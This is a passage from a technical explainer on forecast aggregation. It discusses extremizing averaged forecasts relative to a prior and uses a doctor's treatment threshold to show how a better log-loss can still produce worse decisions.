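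The gains in the table are also probably somewhat too large, because Baron and colleagues chose *a* using the same questions they scored it on. They used the Brier score, and log-loss would penalize an extreme miss more. They later found cases where the best *a* was below 1, presumably because the original judgments were much too extreme. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, accepts that the method has worked well in practice but expresses caution about the extra adjustable number. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when an average should instead be made less extreme.

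*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* explains that the adjustment should push a forecast away from the neutral value, here the prior probability, rather than toward the nearer end of the scale. If the prior probability is 1% and the average forecast is 10%, doubling the forecast's log-odds lowers it to 1.2%, while doubling its distance from the prior in log-odds raises it to 55%.

### Forecasts that fall below an action threshold

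Log-loss can improve while decisions get worse. Baron and colleagues consider a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a condition that may be absent. If unnecessary treatment does harm F and a missed case does harm M, the doctor should treat when the probability of the condition exceeds

T = F / (F + M)

Suppose label 1 means that a patient has the condition, and the treatment is dangerous enough that F is 19 and M is 1. The threshold for treating is then 0.95. For patients at x = 6, the raw forecast of 0.99988 and the averaged forecast of 0.986 both lead to treatment, but the mixture's forecast of 0.90 does not.

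If 97% of these patients have the condition, the mixture has the better log-loss, 0.17 nats compared with 0.27 for the raw forecast, but using it to decide treatment causes more harm. Treating 1,000 such patients, as we would under the raw forecast, harms 30 of them unnecessarily, for a total harm of 570. Under the mixture we would treat none and miss 970 cases, for a total harm of 970, which is 70% higher.

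Log-loss allows this because it averages over many possible thresholds. Suppose that F + M is always 1, so F equals T and M equals 1 − T. If the condition is present and the forecast is P, the doctor makes a mistake only when T lies above P, and the mistake costs 1 − T. Baron and colleagues show that if all thresholds are equally common, the expected cost is

∫ (1 − T) dT from P to 1 = (1 − P)² / 2

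which is proportional to the Brier score. Giving each threshold a weight of 1/(T(1 − T)) changes the integral to −ln P, which is log-loss. A lower log-loss therefore means lower costs across this whole range of decisions, with the most weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. It promises nothing about the single threshold of 0.95.

The hedger can answer that the mixture hedged too much, since it gave 0.90 to an event with a frequency of 97%. A weight of 0.94 would have given 0.97, and the doctor would have treated. If only 80% of these patients had the condition, treating all 1,000 would cause a harm of 3,800 and treating none a harm of 800, so the original mixture would have prevented most of the harm by leading the doctor not to treat. Treating is the better choice only if more than 95% of such patients have the condition, and a doctor who knows this threshold can check the rate among earlier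 patients like these.
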